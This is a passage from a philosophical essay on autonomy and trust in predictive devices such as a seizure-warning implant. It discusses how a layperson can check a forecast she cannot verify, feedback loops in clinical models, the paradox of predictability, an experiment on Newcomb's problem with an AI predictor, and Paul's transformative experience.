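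Suppose that the implant failed overnight and the light would have been red whatever her brain was doing. She thinks the same thoughts and reaches the same decision. She has lost a day's work for nothing, but a fault she could not have noticed does not seem to have taken the decision away from her. If the fault lasts for months, she will lose control over whether the days she spends at home are the dangerous ones, which is a serious loss of practical autonomy. Weimer and Taylor would still say that she decides autonomously, and they seem to be right about decisional autonomy.

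In the next case, the implant works, but she received it yesterday and nobody has told her how often it is right. How much this matters depends on how she responds. She might admit that she has little idea whether to believe the red light, and stay at home anyway because she has plenty of leave. She has then allowed for her poor information. If she instead treats the light as settling the matter, she is like a Norman who never wonders where his belief came from, though she has less excuse because she knows there is a device to ask about.

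Suppose instead that she has good evidence about the implant and can also get an independent estimate in ten minutes at a clinic next door. The clinic gives her more evidence, and whether she uses it can show how she makes up her mind. If she walks past it on every red morning for a year and never thinks of going in, she is behaving like Truetemp with his thermometer, unless she has already compared the two estimates many times and found that they agree. Her decisions would be no less her own if the clinic closed. The lack of a second source does most harm when someone controls the first. George's staff, for example, could hardly have kept deceiving him if he had also had an honest source outside their control.

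The last feature changes the verdict most. Suppose the driver's husband wants her at home on Thursdays and uses an app to turn the light red on those days. She reasons as carefully as ever, but every Thursday she does what he has decided. If a software fault turned the light red on the same days, she would have the same false beliefs and miss the same work. By the argument from Courtney and the skis, she should be equally autonomous in both cases.

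But the two situations differ once she changes her plans. If she starts to work on Wednesdays instead, the fault will keep producing red Thursdays, whereas her husband will switch to Wednesdays. If she becomes suspicious of red lights, he can arrange a few convincing blue ones. Gideon Yaffe has made a similar point about coercers and manipulators, who keep track of whether their targets comply. The software fault spoils some of her decisions, but she can avoid its effects, even by accident. Her husband adjusts to whatever she does, as George's advisers adjust to George.

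He could steer her without sending any false reports. In an earlier example, a 60 per cent chance of a seizure during the day came to about 2 per cent for a half-hour drive. Suppose the unit can display either figure, correctly labelled, and he knows the larger one frightens her. On days when he wants her at home, he makes it show 60 per cent. On other days, when her risk is the same, he makes it show 2 per cent. She is more likely to escape his influence than she was with the false red light, because she could work out one figure from the other, but until she does, he strongly influences when she goes out.

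On Taylor's account, her decisions remain her own if he has the app but never uses it, because control requires that the controller's actions produce the decision. The same is true if he meant to turn the light red this Thursday but the implant detected a real risk and turned it red before he picked up his phone. In that case, she would not have decided for herself if he had acted sooner.

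## What can be checked when the event itself cannot

The driver whose husband turns her light red on Thursdays could detect the pattern by recording the date of each red light for a few months. Seeing that nearly all of them fell on Thursdays would give her a reason to distrust them, even if she didn't know whether a seizure had been coming on any of those days. This is a problem for the argument that unchecked reliance hands the decision to the device, because one of its premises is that a person who cannot check a forecast has no grounds for disputing it. The driver may be able to learn a good deal about the device even though she can't verify today's warning.

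### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, and lists five kinds of evidence that she might have:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by qualified third parties, including formal credentials
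- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson often can't follow the arguments of two disagreeing experts, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that coaching can make a witness seem better informed than he is.

Goldman argues that a layperson may be able to check an expert's track record even if she can't judge the expert's answers when they are given. Whether she can judge a statement depends on her position, which may change. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see the answer. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that the astronomer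 has some special way of knowing.

It also matters how easily a guess could have been right. Goldman points out that a doctor who chooses among tens of thousands of medicines and picks the one that works is unlikely to have been lucky. A light that can only turn red or blue will be right by luck much more often, so it needs a longer record.

### How much a record proves

Suppose the light has been right 20 times in a row. If its error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)^20. This equals 0.05 when e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or nearly 14 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, a perfect record of 20 does not rule out a device that is wrong about one time in seven. She would need 59 correct predictions in a row to bring the upper limit on the error rate below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

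Even this is too generous, because it treats all correct predictions alike. In the earlier invented figures, she has seizures on 4 per cent of days, so a broken unit that always showed blue would have a 44 per cent chance of being right 20 days in a row. To find out whether the light predicts her seizures, she has to look at the days when she had one, about four in every 100. Even if the light was red on all four, it could still miss about half of her seizures in the long run.

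Since a red light is better read as a 43 per cent chance of a seizure than as a yes-or-no prediction, the driver should also check the device's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often seizures happen. She would see about 31 red days in a year, and even with a perfectly calibrated device, the share with seizures could easily be anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent. Calibration is also not enough on its own, because a unit that displayed "4 per cent" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would never help her choose between one day and another.

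### Tests on cases with known answers

Developers can run the implant's program on old recordings when they already know what followed, and collect thousands of results in an afternoon instead of waiting for new seizures. The test is only informative if the program did not learn from those recordings and the recordings resemble the user's own. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that tests on held-out data from the developer's own source almost always overstate how well a model will do elsewhere. Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

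A test can also count warnings that come too late as successes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a study of the same model by Kamran and colleagues. The study measured roughly how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, so a result of 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.87 for all the model's predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had responded, for example by ordering a blood culture. Part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis seems to have come from the clinicians' own suspicions. Similarly, an implant that turned red only as a seizure began could do very well in a careless test but be useless to someone deciding whether to drive.

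Sometimes a program does very well on one test and fails the next for reasons nobody can identify. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a program that estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. When its developers trained it on one family of simulations, it could not do this for galaxies from another family. An implant tested only on hospital patients might likewise fail on someone who has a job, drinks alcohol and sleeps badly.

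### Second sources and motives

The driver might ask for a second forecast. Suppose another device is as accurate as her implant and its errors are independent of the implant's. If both show red, the chance of a seizure rises from 43 to about 93 per cent. But if the second device runs the same program on the same signals, the chance is still 43 per cent.

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Asking a thousand of them is no better than asking the guru. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time adds no evidence if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Agreement adds evidence when it comes from someone who might have noticed if the guru were wrong.

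It can be hard to tell whether a source is independent. Two companies may have trained their programs on the same recordings. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows that a hospital model may depend on traces of what the doctors already think. Such a model is not a fully independent second opinion, and its output may add nothing to the doctors' judgement.

A source's motives are often easier to investigate. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might choose to study their most promising drugs, but the gap gives readers a reason to ask who paid for a study. Readers who know a source's motives can tell which way its errors are likely to lean,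 but not how large they are. Competition doesn't reliably correct these errors. A Project Syndicate commentary describes sceptics who doubt that the market for pundits rewards accuracy, because the media may prefer pundits who cater to popular prejudices. Buyers of seizure headbands could also fail to reward accuracy if they can't compare the products' records.

### When the past is a poor guide

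These checks cover other days and other patients. To apply the results to this morning, the driver has to assume that today resembles those cases in whatever ways affect the device. A longer record can't prove this assumption, but she can look for signs that it is false.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) discusses *dataset shift*, in which a system performs worse because the data it now receives differ from the data used to develop it. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, wealthier patients may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to get tested for a rare disease. For the driver, the change might be a new medicine, a pregnancy or an electrode that has moved.

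Manufacturers can respond by updating the program, but then the record describes an older version. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The new version may be better on average and still be wrong about the second patient. If the driver's implant updated itself last night, her two years of notes describe a program she no longer has. The manufacturer could run the new version on her old recordings and tell her how many of the old version's correct forecasts the new one also gets right.

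### How heeding a warning destroys the evidence

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast weather forecasts with forecasts that can affect the outcome they predict. Predicting rain doesn't affect whether it falls. But if a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously, doctors may give fluids and prevent the drop. The model's success in prompting treatment then makes it seem to have overestimated the risk.

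The driver's notes have the same problem if she takes a rescue medicine on every red day. If the medicine always works, she will record 84 red days in 1,000 and no seizures on them, whether the light predicts her seizures well or turns red at random.

She can still check the light on blue days, when she would have about 37 seizures if the light were random, instead of 4. If she knows how often she had seizures before, and nothing else in her treatment has changed, she can tell that the light predicts better than chance. But on blue days she sees only the seizures the light missed. A light that was red on 500 days, including every day on which a seizure was coming, would have a perfect record on blue days, and she would never learn how many of those 500 days she could have spent as she liked.

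Whether a driver can check a seizure warning depends partly on the precaution she takes. Staying at home makes a seizure less dangerous but does not prevent it, so if she stays at home without taking the medicine, and has someone with her, she can still find out whether the warning was right.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent. The hospital refuses ECMO to a patient with a predicted chance of 9 per cent, and the patient dies. When developers retrain the model on deaths like this one, it predicts a zero chance of survival for the next such patient.

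A model can even become more accurate because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the dying patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner than before, and the model becomes better at distinguishing long from short survival. The paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts, so it is useless for deciding on treatment. The driver's light could still be useful under the same conditions, because a warning that leaves her seizures unchanged may prevent a crash. Anyone judging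 a device by its calibration therefore has to ask which outcome the warnings were supposed to change.

### What it costs to get the evidence back

As a remedy, *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes leaving a group of people without risk scores, so that developers can update a model using outcomes that the scores did not influence.

Suppose the driver's implant withheld one red warning in ten at random and showed blue instead. Over 1,000 days it would withhold about eight warnings, and she would have three or four seizures without notice. She could learn very little from eight cases. The blue light would also become less reassuring, since the risk on a blue day would rise from about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. With 100 patients, researchers would have about 840 withheld warnings and could estimate quite precisely how often a red warning is a false alarm, but the patients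 would have about 360 seizures without notice.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare ways to choose which patients go without a risk score. Choosing patients at random gives the best evidence, but it is done without their consent. Volunteers consent, but they are probably unlike other patients, so the updated model may be less accurate for everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all her patients alike, but makes care depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues observe that patients without a score keep all their treatment options but lose information that would help them choose. They also think that some risks would be too great even for volunteers. Withholding warnings from people who drive looks like such a case, since other people on the road have not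 agreed to the risk.

One gentler method is for a manufacturer to run a new implant for several months with the light switched off, while the patient lives as she did before. She would miss those months of warnings, and the evidence would become more dated once the light was on. Another is for hospitals to pause the response to a prediction for everyone, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that this can leave a trained team with nothing to do. They prefer randomised trials, in which some patients get the intervention and others don't. Evaluators usually judge the model only on the untreated group. Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients, reweighting them to resemble people who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. This makes a small trial more informative.

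Trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date before its trial ends. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials that randomly assigned hospitals or wards to use a model. Even an excellent trial would show only how well the implant works on average for people like the driver, and it may work better or worse for her.

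A trial can also measure whether people are better off with the warnings, which accuracy does not show. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that the same model can produce different outcomes depending on what clinicians do with it. *RESCUE* (2026) tested alarms that interrupt robots when a task seems to be going wrong. In its two main conditions, no real alarm demonstrably did better than never intervening. That comparison was necessary because even a decoy alarm that the researchers had deliberately inverted did better than alarms at random times. The driver's life with the implant should likewise be compared with her life before it.

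### Is known reliability enough?

Suppose all these checks turn out well, but nobody can explain how the implant gets from a recording to a red light. Does the driver need to know how it does this?

Supporters of *computational reliabilism* hold that people are justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliably correct. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), the evidence of that reliability lies outside the algorithm, such as in test results and the competence of the people who build and maintain it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives a user reasons to consider an output in further deliberation, and that other information can defeat those reasons.

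Doboszewski and Elder defend a similar view for black holes, which astronomers can't visit to inspect. They argue that astronomers can still trust an opaque program if its developers train it on a wide enough range of possibilities, keep track of the biases their choices introduce, and test it where other methods have already given answers. In cases without established answers, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the fine detail in images from PRIMO, a program that produces pictures sharper than the telescopes can resolve. PRIMO fills in that detail from simulations, and no independent method can check it.

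Hatherley doubts that reliability settles as much as this suggests. A system may be better than doctors across the whole population but worse for patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other. If the implant is excellent for adults in general but mediocre for women with the driver's type of epilepsy, it is unclear which figure she should use. The narrower group resembles her more, but it may contain only a dozen patients.

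*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes a different objection. Someone who asks why a bank's computer rejected her credit card application wants a justification, and a description of what caused the output would not give her one. This is persuasive about credit cards but less so about seizures, because a bank's refusal is a decision that someone should be able to defend and a seizure is not. So reliability may be enough for a predictive device. But if an advisory device tells its user to stay at home, she can reasonably ask for the reasons behind the value it assigns to her journey.

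Explanations can still help with a pure forecast. If the driver knew that the light had turned red because of a pattern caused by missed doses, she would know not to count last night's missed dose again. But the explanation has to be true. Hatherley notes that many explanation tools are separate programs that only approximate a system's reasoning, and that some give reassuring explanations of untrained models. Developers therefore need to test the explanation too, for instance by changing the feature it mentions and checking whether the forecast changes.

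*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that opacity makes no difference to whether tests establish reliability, but points out that ordinary people lack the expertise to run such tests. The driver has to trust whoever ran them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, put more weight on the trained judgement of users. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags a man as a threat, but a human operator sees on video that he is unarmed. The operator can correct the system because the man is in view. The driver can't see a predicted seizure, so she has to use her judgement to decide when to trust the light.

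In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between how much they trusted the answers and how often they checked them (correlation 0.01). About two-thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, and 68 per cent said they always verify factual content. The survey relied on self-reports, mostly from students, and used a single question each to measure trust and checking. Still, the results suggest that people can check routinely even when they trust the answers. Chatbot users can usually look up the answer somewhere else, which the driver can't do. For her, the routine would be keeping notes and asking about updates.

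### Which checks remain

The driver can ask how a device works, how independent it is and what incentives lie behind it, whatever kind of event it predicts. Whether she can compare its forecasts with outcomes depends on why she cannot check the event.

| Why she cannot verify the forecast | Her own record | Tests on known cases | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event has not happened yet | Usable once the day is over | Usable | Time |
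| It may happen unobserved | Misleading on its own | Usable if something recorded the events | A witness or a separate recording |
| Her response may prevent it | Shows missed events but not false alarms | Usable if nobody acted on the forecasts | Withheld warnings or a trial |
| It belongs to a course of action she did not take | No direct evidence | Only on people who took that course | Nothing for her own case |

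Goldman's solution works so well for his eclipse example because the eclipse belongs in the top row. No one will ever be able to observe whether a prediction in the bottom row came true.

### What a patient would have wanted

When a patient is unconscious, relatives in many countries are supposed to choose as she would have chosen, a standard known as *substituted judgment*. What she would have chosen is a purely counterfactual question, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Most people leave no written instructions, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that relatives and other surrogates often predict wrongly what patients would want.

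In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their lives, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate an unconscious patient's preferences from characteristics such as her age, education and religion. A more recent proposal would fine-tune a language model on what the patient herself has left online, such as social media posts.

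Developers could test either tool by predicting the choices of people who are able to answer, then asking them. But this checks the predictions against what people say about an imagined illness while they are well enough to be asked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. If each change reversed a yes-or-no choice, a tool that matched every earlier answer would match only about 70 per cent of the later ones. Asking patients who recover would not solve the problem, because surviving a treatment may change what they think of it, and patients who died can't be asked.

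A second source also helps less than usual. If the patient's sister disagrees with the model's prediction, nobody can find out later which was right, so neither builds up a track record on this kind of question.

The basis of the prediction also matters more here than it does for a seizure. Suppose two tools are equally accurate in tests, and both predict that a patient would refuse a ventilator. One relies on the fact that most people of her age and religion refuse. The other relies on a message she sent her sister after their father died, saying she never wanted to be kept alive like that. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that treatment should follow a patient's own values rather than correlations across a population. A reliabilist could treat the two tools alike, as with two seizure predictors. But the message gives a reason the patient herself had for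 refusing, while her age may not have been a reason for her at all.

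## Forecasts of a person's own choices and experiences

An unconscious patient never learns what a preference predictor forecasts about her, so the forecast can't change her mind. Someone who is awake can react to a forecast of her own choice. Suppose an app analyses the driver's habits and displays "You will drive to work today" one morning. She can't check this in advance, just as she can't check a forecast of a seizure. But she can make it false by choosing not to drive, whereas she can't prevent a seizure by deciding not to have one.

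Whether the message threatens her autonomy more than the red light does depends on whether she sees the forecast and what she does with it. It may still seem the greater threat because it appears to settle something she has not yet decided.

### People who hear what they will do

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reconstruct a puzzle that philosophers debated in the 1960s and 1970s. The puzzle is set in a deterministic universe, where the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. A predictor inside this universe, with unlimited information and computing power, must write down at a set time whether a voter will choose 0 or 1 in a referendum. The prediction P is correct when P = A, where A is the voter's later action.

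Suppose that the voter sees the prediction and always does the opposite, so that A = not-P. A correct prediction requires A = P, so P would have to equal not-P, which is impossible. This is the *paradox of predictability*. More information would not help the predictor. If it writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, anyone who knows this can work out that the voter will choose 1, but the predictor can't write 1 without making the voter choose 0. An observer outside the universe could predict the vote, because that prediction would not influence the voter. Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe can announce a correct prediction, even though it makes every action predictable from outside.

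The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a similar case with probabilities. A machine predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy when they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, is shown the probability that he will do something. He does it if the figure is below 50 per cent and refuses if it is 50 per cent or more, so any figure the machine shows him will be badly wrong.

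This depends on how abruptly Bob changes course. Suppose the driver also dislikes being predictable, but only mildly. Her chance of driving is 90 per cent if the app shows 0, and falls by half a percentage point for each point the app shows. If the app shows 60 per cent, her chance of driving is 90 − 30, or 60 per cent. An app that allowed for her reaction could therefore show her a well-calibrated forecast every morning.

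Few people always defy predictions, as Bob does, or always follow them. Rummens and Cuypers think that most people's reactions depend on what else they learn. Someone may reject a prediction because she discovers that the predictor wants to manipulate her. Or she may learn that it relies on a biological or social influence she had never noticed, ask whether the desires behind her usual behaviour are really hers, and decide to act differently. Rummens and Cuypers call this *take-it-or-leave-it control* over revealed predictions, and argue that people can have it even in a deterministic universe.

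### What the paradox shows about freedom

Defying a prediction takes very little intelligence. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes green when it receives the prediction "red" and red when it receives "green". Nobody would call the box free, and Rummens and Cuypers hold that unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for freedom. If someone correctly predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed, and the man sees no good reason not to, the prediction does not make his help any less free.

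Ismael explains why even a predictor that seems to know everything fails to predict what the box will do. The predictor would need to know the total state of the world, and no part of the world can gather that much information. However many past events it knows about, others it has missed could still change the outcome. Its prediction also affects what the box does, so it would have to predict its own prediction, revise it accordingly, and then start again. Ismael calls such effects of a prediction on its outcome *interference effects*. For example, a published election forecast can affect who votes.

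Ismael also explains why people relate to their own choices differently from how an observer does. In her account, a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Similarly, the driver can't be wrong about what she decides, because deciding makes it true. She can use what she knows about herself to predict whether she will carry out the decision, but the evidence doesn't force her to decide one way or the other. She also can't just wait to see whether the app is right, because waiting won't usually produce a decision.

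Ismael does not draw conclusions about free will, though she thinks the ability to defy revealed predictions has a good claim to capture the sense in which people are free. Rummens and Cuypers only conjecture that take-it-or-leave-it control is an essential part of free agency. The paradox itself supports the more modest claim that someone who sees a prediction of her choice need not regard the matter as closed. It does not show that her choice has no prior causes, that she could defy a prediction she never sees, or that she has the self-control to act differently. For example, an addict who hears that he will take the drug tonight may hate the prediction and still take it.

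Habitually defying predictions can even make a person easier to control. If the driver always does the opposite of what her app predicts, her husband can keep her at home by making the app display "You will drive". King George's staff used his devotion to his kingdom in much the same way. The driver governs herself better if she can accept or reject a prediction for her own reasons.

The opposite mistake is to treat the prediction as a reason to act as predicted. The decision theorist James Joyce, whom the blog post quotes, says it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." A forecast of one's own conduct can still be useful. If the app shows the driver that she will probably forget her medicine on Friday, she can set an alarm to make that less likely. This is often the best way to use an unwelcome forecast.

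### Newcomb's problem

People can't defy a prediction if nobody tells them what it is, but they may still know that somebody has made one. Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem led philosophers to ask whether knowing this should affect people's choices.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the usual version. A person may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already examined her and guessed which she will do. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it guessed that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it guessed that she would take both. Nobody can change the contents now.

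According to *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the action that would be the best news about what they will receive. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, those who take one box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, while those who take both can expect $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $101,000. So this theory recommends taking one box. According to *causal decision theory*, people should consider only what their action can cause. Taking the second box can't remove money from the first, and it adds $1,000 whatever the first contains, so this theory recommends taking both.

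With these payoffs, the theories disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent. Nozick presumed that at 60 per cent accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks many people would take only one, although he argues that taking both is rational in any version that could be set up with today's technology.

### An experiment with an AI predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested a small version of the problem on 1,305 people in four preregistered online studies. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. In the main conditions, the researchers told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and that this prediction had already settled what was in Box B, but did not say how accurate the system was. No algorithm predicted anything, so the results concern people's beliefs about AI,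 not its abilities.

| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both | $4 | $1 |

In the first study, 200 people faced either the supposed AI or a random picker wheel that filled Box B without predicting anything. In the AI group, 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent in the random group. The second study had 601 participants and also varied whether they interacted with the system first. Some chatted with a chatbot instructed to profile them and then announce that it knew what they would do next. The interaction made no detectable difference. In the AI groups, 42 per cent of those who chatted first and 45 per cent of those who did not took only Box B, compared with 15.3 per cent in each of the two random groups.

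Across both studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds that participants would take only Box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar, by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40 per cent of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority over their behaviour. That figure is too high an estimate of the AI's influence, because many people also took only Box B when a random device filled it. In the second study, the AI framing raised the share who took only Box B by about 28 percentage points.

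The researchers also calculate that the shift reduced average earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent. Everyone who took one box gave up one dollar, so the percentage lost depends on what was in Box B. If it always held $3, these participants got $3 instead of $4, and average earnings fell by 10.7 per cent. If it was always empty, they got nothing instead of $1, and the average fell by 42.9 per cent.

The effect also occurs when human experts make the prediction. In the third study, 303 people read three stories, such as one about a phone company that had already used a prediction to decide which customers would get a discount for using little data. The customer must then choose whether to accept a free data coupon. Declining it can't affect the discount, but it is what a low-data user might do. Across the stories, people gave up the extra benefit in 10.6 per cent of cases when nobody had made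 a prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had, and 36.6 per cent when human experts had.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI always predicted "only B" for half of them and "both" for the other half. In the second group, the share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6 per cent in the last round. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3 per cent in the random groups of the second study and infer that the AI's influence survived repeated failures. This comparison is loose, because those groups played only once and the fourth study had no random group.

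The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation may be enough. When the AI always predicted "both", Box B was always empty, so people who kept finding nothing in it had an ordinary reason to start taking Box A as well. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy could easily conclude that the AI was learning to predict people's choices.

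### Lost autonomy or a defensible choice?

Naito and Shirado do not interpret giving up the dollar as irrational in itself, because evidential reasoning can support it. It does so only if the participant thought the AI was accurate enough. If the participant put the chance of a correct prediction at p, the expected value was 3p dollars for taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars for taking both. Taking only Box B had the higher expected value only when p was above two-thirds.

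In the second study, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Some participants no doubt thought the AI was more accurate, but those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates, so belief in the AI's accuracy does not by itself explain who gave up the dollar. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups also differed in how closely they connected their final choice with what they had expected to do. Their statistical model is consistent with this, but it gives only an 82.6 per cent probability that the AI framing strengthened the connection.

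An older experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal describes, provides a clearer case for evidential reasoning. They let 40 people take either Box B alone or both Box B and Box A, which held 20 points. They told the participants that a program had predicted their choice, and that 92 per cent of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. On these figures, taking only Box B yields an average of 230 points and taking both yields 62.5. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took only Box B. The figures were invented, but participants who believed them had a respectable argument for taking only Box B.

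Participants' explanations in the newer study suggest that they gave up the dollar for different reasons. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to maximise the return was to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B". This is evidential reasoning, and the decision looks like the participant's own even if causal decision theorists are right that it was a mistake. Others said they expected the AI to predict that they would play safe, so they did the opposite. If they were right about the prediction, Box B was empty and they got nothing. They had misunderstood the payoffs, but they were defying the AI, so it is hard to say that they treated it as an authority.

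Neither kind of mistake shows that the AI took over the decision. People can lose money through their own bad reasoning. The result would be more worrying if participants had felt that they could only do what the AI had foreseen, or would have kept taking only one box after learning that its predictions were worthless. The fall in one-boxing over five rounds suggests that many people responded to evidence. The 30.6 per cent who still took only Box B at the end might include some who could not respond to it, but also some who thought the AI was bound to change its prediction eventually.

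Naito and Shirado describe a real danger when they write about narrowing the futures people consider. Someone who is sure that the AI is right will consider only the two outcomes in which its prediction matches her choice, $3 for one box and $1 for both, and will overlook the possibility of getting $4. Likewise, a driver who is sure that her app can predict what she will do may never seriously consider staying at home, even if the app gives her no advice.

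### Experiences nobody can imagine in advance

Some forecasts concern what a choice will be like for the person who makes it. So far, the driver has been able to take the probability of a seizure from a device and decide for herself how much each outcome matters. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's biggest decisions, people can't work out how much the outcomes will matter to them either.

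*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) begins with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*, because a person can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her deepest preferences. Having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

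Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child in the usual way, by asking what it would be like for them. To choose rationally, Paul says, a person has to give each outcome at least a rough value. But someone without children can't know what having a child would be like for her, so she has no rational basis for putting a value on it. The argument applies whether she decides to have a child or to remain childless, and Paul does not conclude that either choice is wrong.

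This difficulty goes beyond not knowing the probabilities. A diner who has no idea how good a restaurant is can order the dish whose worst version would be least bad. She can follow that rule without knowing any probabilities, but she has to know how much she would dislike each dish at its worst. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how much she might dislike it, so she can't use the rule to decide whether to order it.

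### Asking others and consulting statistics

Paul accepts that people can learn something about such a choice from those who have made it, but thinks they still have to decide how far that testimony applies to them. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, she imagines someone whose friends have all become vampires. They love it and urge her to join them, but say that a human can't understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what she would want, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

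Another remedy is to ignore what parenthood would feel like and choose whatever makes most people better off. Paul reports that the research is mixed, but that many studies find lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, deciding not to have one only because of these studies. If the findings were reversed, the same approach would require Anne, who has always expected to be miserable as a parent, to have a child. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. In her view, prospective parents face a dilemma because they can decide rationally only by setting aside what they personally think about having a child.

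Sally's decision seems bizarre largely because she gives her own wish no weight. On the total evidence view, she could treat that wish as evidence that she differs from the average parent. Paul would reply that nobody yet knows which psychological traits predict who will be glad to have had children, so Sally would only be guessing that she is an exception. Research could partly fill this gap, but Paul doubts that it could do so completely, because Sally would still need to know things about herself that she can learn only by becoming a parent.

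### Replies to Paul

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects many replies to Paul. Some philosophers deny that parenthood is as unknowable as she thinks. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about it by raising a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Paul answers that if such an experience is similar enough to parenthood, the person has already been transformed. This keeps her definition intact, but it implies that parenthood may not be transformative for everyone.

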